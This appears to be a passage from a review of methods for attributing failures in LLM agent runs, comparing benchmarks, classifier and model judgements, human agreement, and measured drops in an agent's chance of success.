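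The wording of the error also makes it easy to find. A simple word-based classifier that scored each step without seeing the others found the error in all 311 ALFAgent runs. It also found 95.2% of the errors in 3,276 runs by another system, smolagents, where the reasoning continues after the error. This helps explain how word counting could reach 90.9% across the whole collection. Xu and Gao point out that the injected steps may state their mistakes plainly enough for a careful reader to notice. Either way, a high score on these runs doesn't show that a method can trace an error across steps.

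In the second benchmark, AFTraj, 108 of the 163 test failures have injected errors and 55 are natural. A classifier that reads only the current step and GPT-4.1 each got 82 right, but mostly different ones:

| Method | Right on injected errors (of 108) | Right on natural failures (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads one step | 71 | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52 | 30 |

With a different mix of failures, one of them would have been clearly ahead. GPT-4.1 is the better choice here for a developer with real failures, although the real and injected failures also involve different kinds of task, since all the coding failures have injected errors.

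In the third benchmark, Aegis, the task is to identify every faulty agent in a conversation. Blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a common measure that gives partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only the exact set of faulty agents counted as correct, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

### Whether a failure has one right answer

All of these scores assume that the label is right. But MP-Bench, a 2026 benchmark paper, argues that analysts can reasonably attribute the same failure to different steps, and that models score poorly largely because benchmarks accept only one answer.

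There is good evidence that single labels are often arbitrary. TRAIL is a collection of 143 agent runs in which people marked every error they found. Naagarajan and Streif counted an average of about four errors per run, and 81% of runs had more than one. The definitions discussed earlier also give different steps even when everyone agrees on what happened.

People and models given the same instructions also often disagree. Shen and colleagues asked a software engineer and Claude Opus 5.5 to find the first mistake in 30 failed coding runs. Neither saw the other's answers or any measurements of the agent's chance of success. They gave the same answer for 15 runs. The engineer found no mistake in 7 runs, and Claude found none in 11.

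Agreement can be much higher when the question is broader. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports how well people agreed on the type of cause behind failures in a software benchmark, for example whether the agent failed or the task itself was defective. It uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The people reached 0.929, so people may agree on what kind of problem occurred even when they would disagree about the exact step. The best model, GPT-5.2 Codex with the ability to run code, reached 0.833. Weaker models too often attributed the agent's failures to the task.

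Agreement also depends on how researchers measure it. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), a researcher reviewed the causes that GPT-5.6 Terra had assigned to 100 failed conversations and changed only one. That is higher agreement than the 15 out of 30 above, but the researcher had already refined the categories in two earlier rounds. The researcher also saw the model's answers first, and it is easier to accept a plausible answer than to reach the same one independently.

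The task is still difficult when the model is asked for several causes instead of one. *AgentSoV* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on Aegis. The agent that GPT-5.5 judged most likely to be at fault was faulty in 67.9% of cases, compared with 44.9% for a random choice. But the model named the exact set of faulty agents in only 8.3% of cases, slightly below the 9.0% for random guessing.

### Comparing judgements with measured effects

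If the benchmarks alone caused the poor scores, models should do well on a test that uses no human labels. In such a test, Shen and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3 to name the first mistake in each of the 47 failed runs for which they had measured the coding agent's chance of success.

The four models gave 188 answers, of which 26 were "no mistake". Only 7 answers named the step with the largest loss. This comparison is a little unfair, since the first mistake may not cause the largest loss, and the measurements often can't locate the largest loss exactly.

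A better test of a step that a model named is whether the agent's chance of success fell there. For 107 of the 162 named steps (66%), the measured chance didn't fall. The measurements could have missed small drops. With 16 continuations before and 16 after a step, a real drop of 10 points would appear as no drop more than a quarter of the time if the agent succeeds in about half of its attempts. But larger drops were also rare. Of the 95 different named steps that Shen and colleagues tested, only four showed a drop of 20 points or more.

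GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also each reported a mistake in 8 of 10 runs that had succeeded, while the engineer and Claude together reported only one. Some of these mistakes may have been real, since agents often recover from errors. But reporting fewer mistakes didn't guarantee accuracy. Among the steps Shen and colleagues could test, half of those the engineer named showed no drop, as did 9 of the 12 that Claude named.

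These results are evidence against the view that poor scores come mainly from flaws in the benchmarks. A model can name a step that a reasonable person would accept as the first mistake, even though that step may not have lowered the agent's chance of success.

Agreement between models is weak confirmation too. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra named the same step in 52 of 57 runs, including the 10 successful ones, probably because they are closely related. GPT-5.5 and o3 agreed in only 21. Developers who take a vote among several models should check that the models are not near copies of each other.

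### From a reading to a test

Reading the record is most useful for deciding what to test. In the replay experiments by Canale and Soulis, actions that models proposed after reading the record often rescued the run. SymTrace used a similar reading to choose where to intervene.

These results need not conflict with those of Shen and colleagues, who found that restarting the coding agent at a step named by a model lowered its expected success by 3 to 8 points. A restart only gives the agent another try, while Canale and Soulis gave it a better action. They also selected failures that tended to recur. A model may be able to fix a run without being able to identify the step where the run's chance of success fell.

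Readers can also suggest several steps instead of one. In one part of TraceElephant, ReCast's first choice was right in 35.7% of runs, but the labelled step was among its first five choices in 78.0%. A shortlist is less useful when the run is short. A single random guess was right about 12.5% of the time in that part of TraceElephant, so five random guesses could include the labelled step in as many as 60% of runs. A reliable shortlist of five would save far more replays in a run of 150 steps.

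Screening many runs needs similar care, because most of them may be fine. Naagarajan and Streif built a monitor that uses an agent's internal states, the text of the run and tool errors. It caught 63% of failures and wrongly flagged 10% of successes. If 5% of runs fail, only a quarter of its warnings are correct, so it can rank runs for a person to review but can't replace the review.

If the record shows that the calculator received a price of 80 euros, a fee of 25% and instructions to subtract the fee, and that it returned 80, a reader can tell from the record alone that the calculator made a local error. To find out whether correcting that error would have given the customer the right refund, somebody has to correct it and run the chain again, because a later stage might have changed the amount again or a second defect might have produced the same refund.
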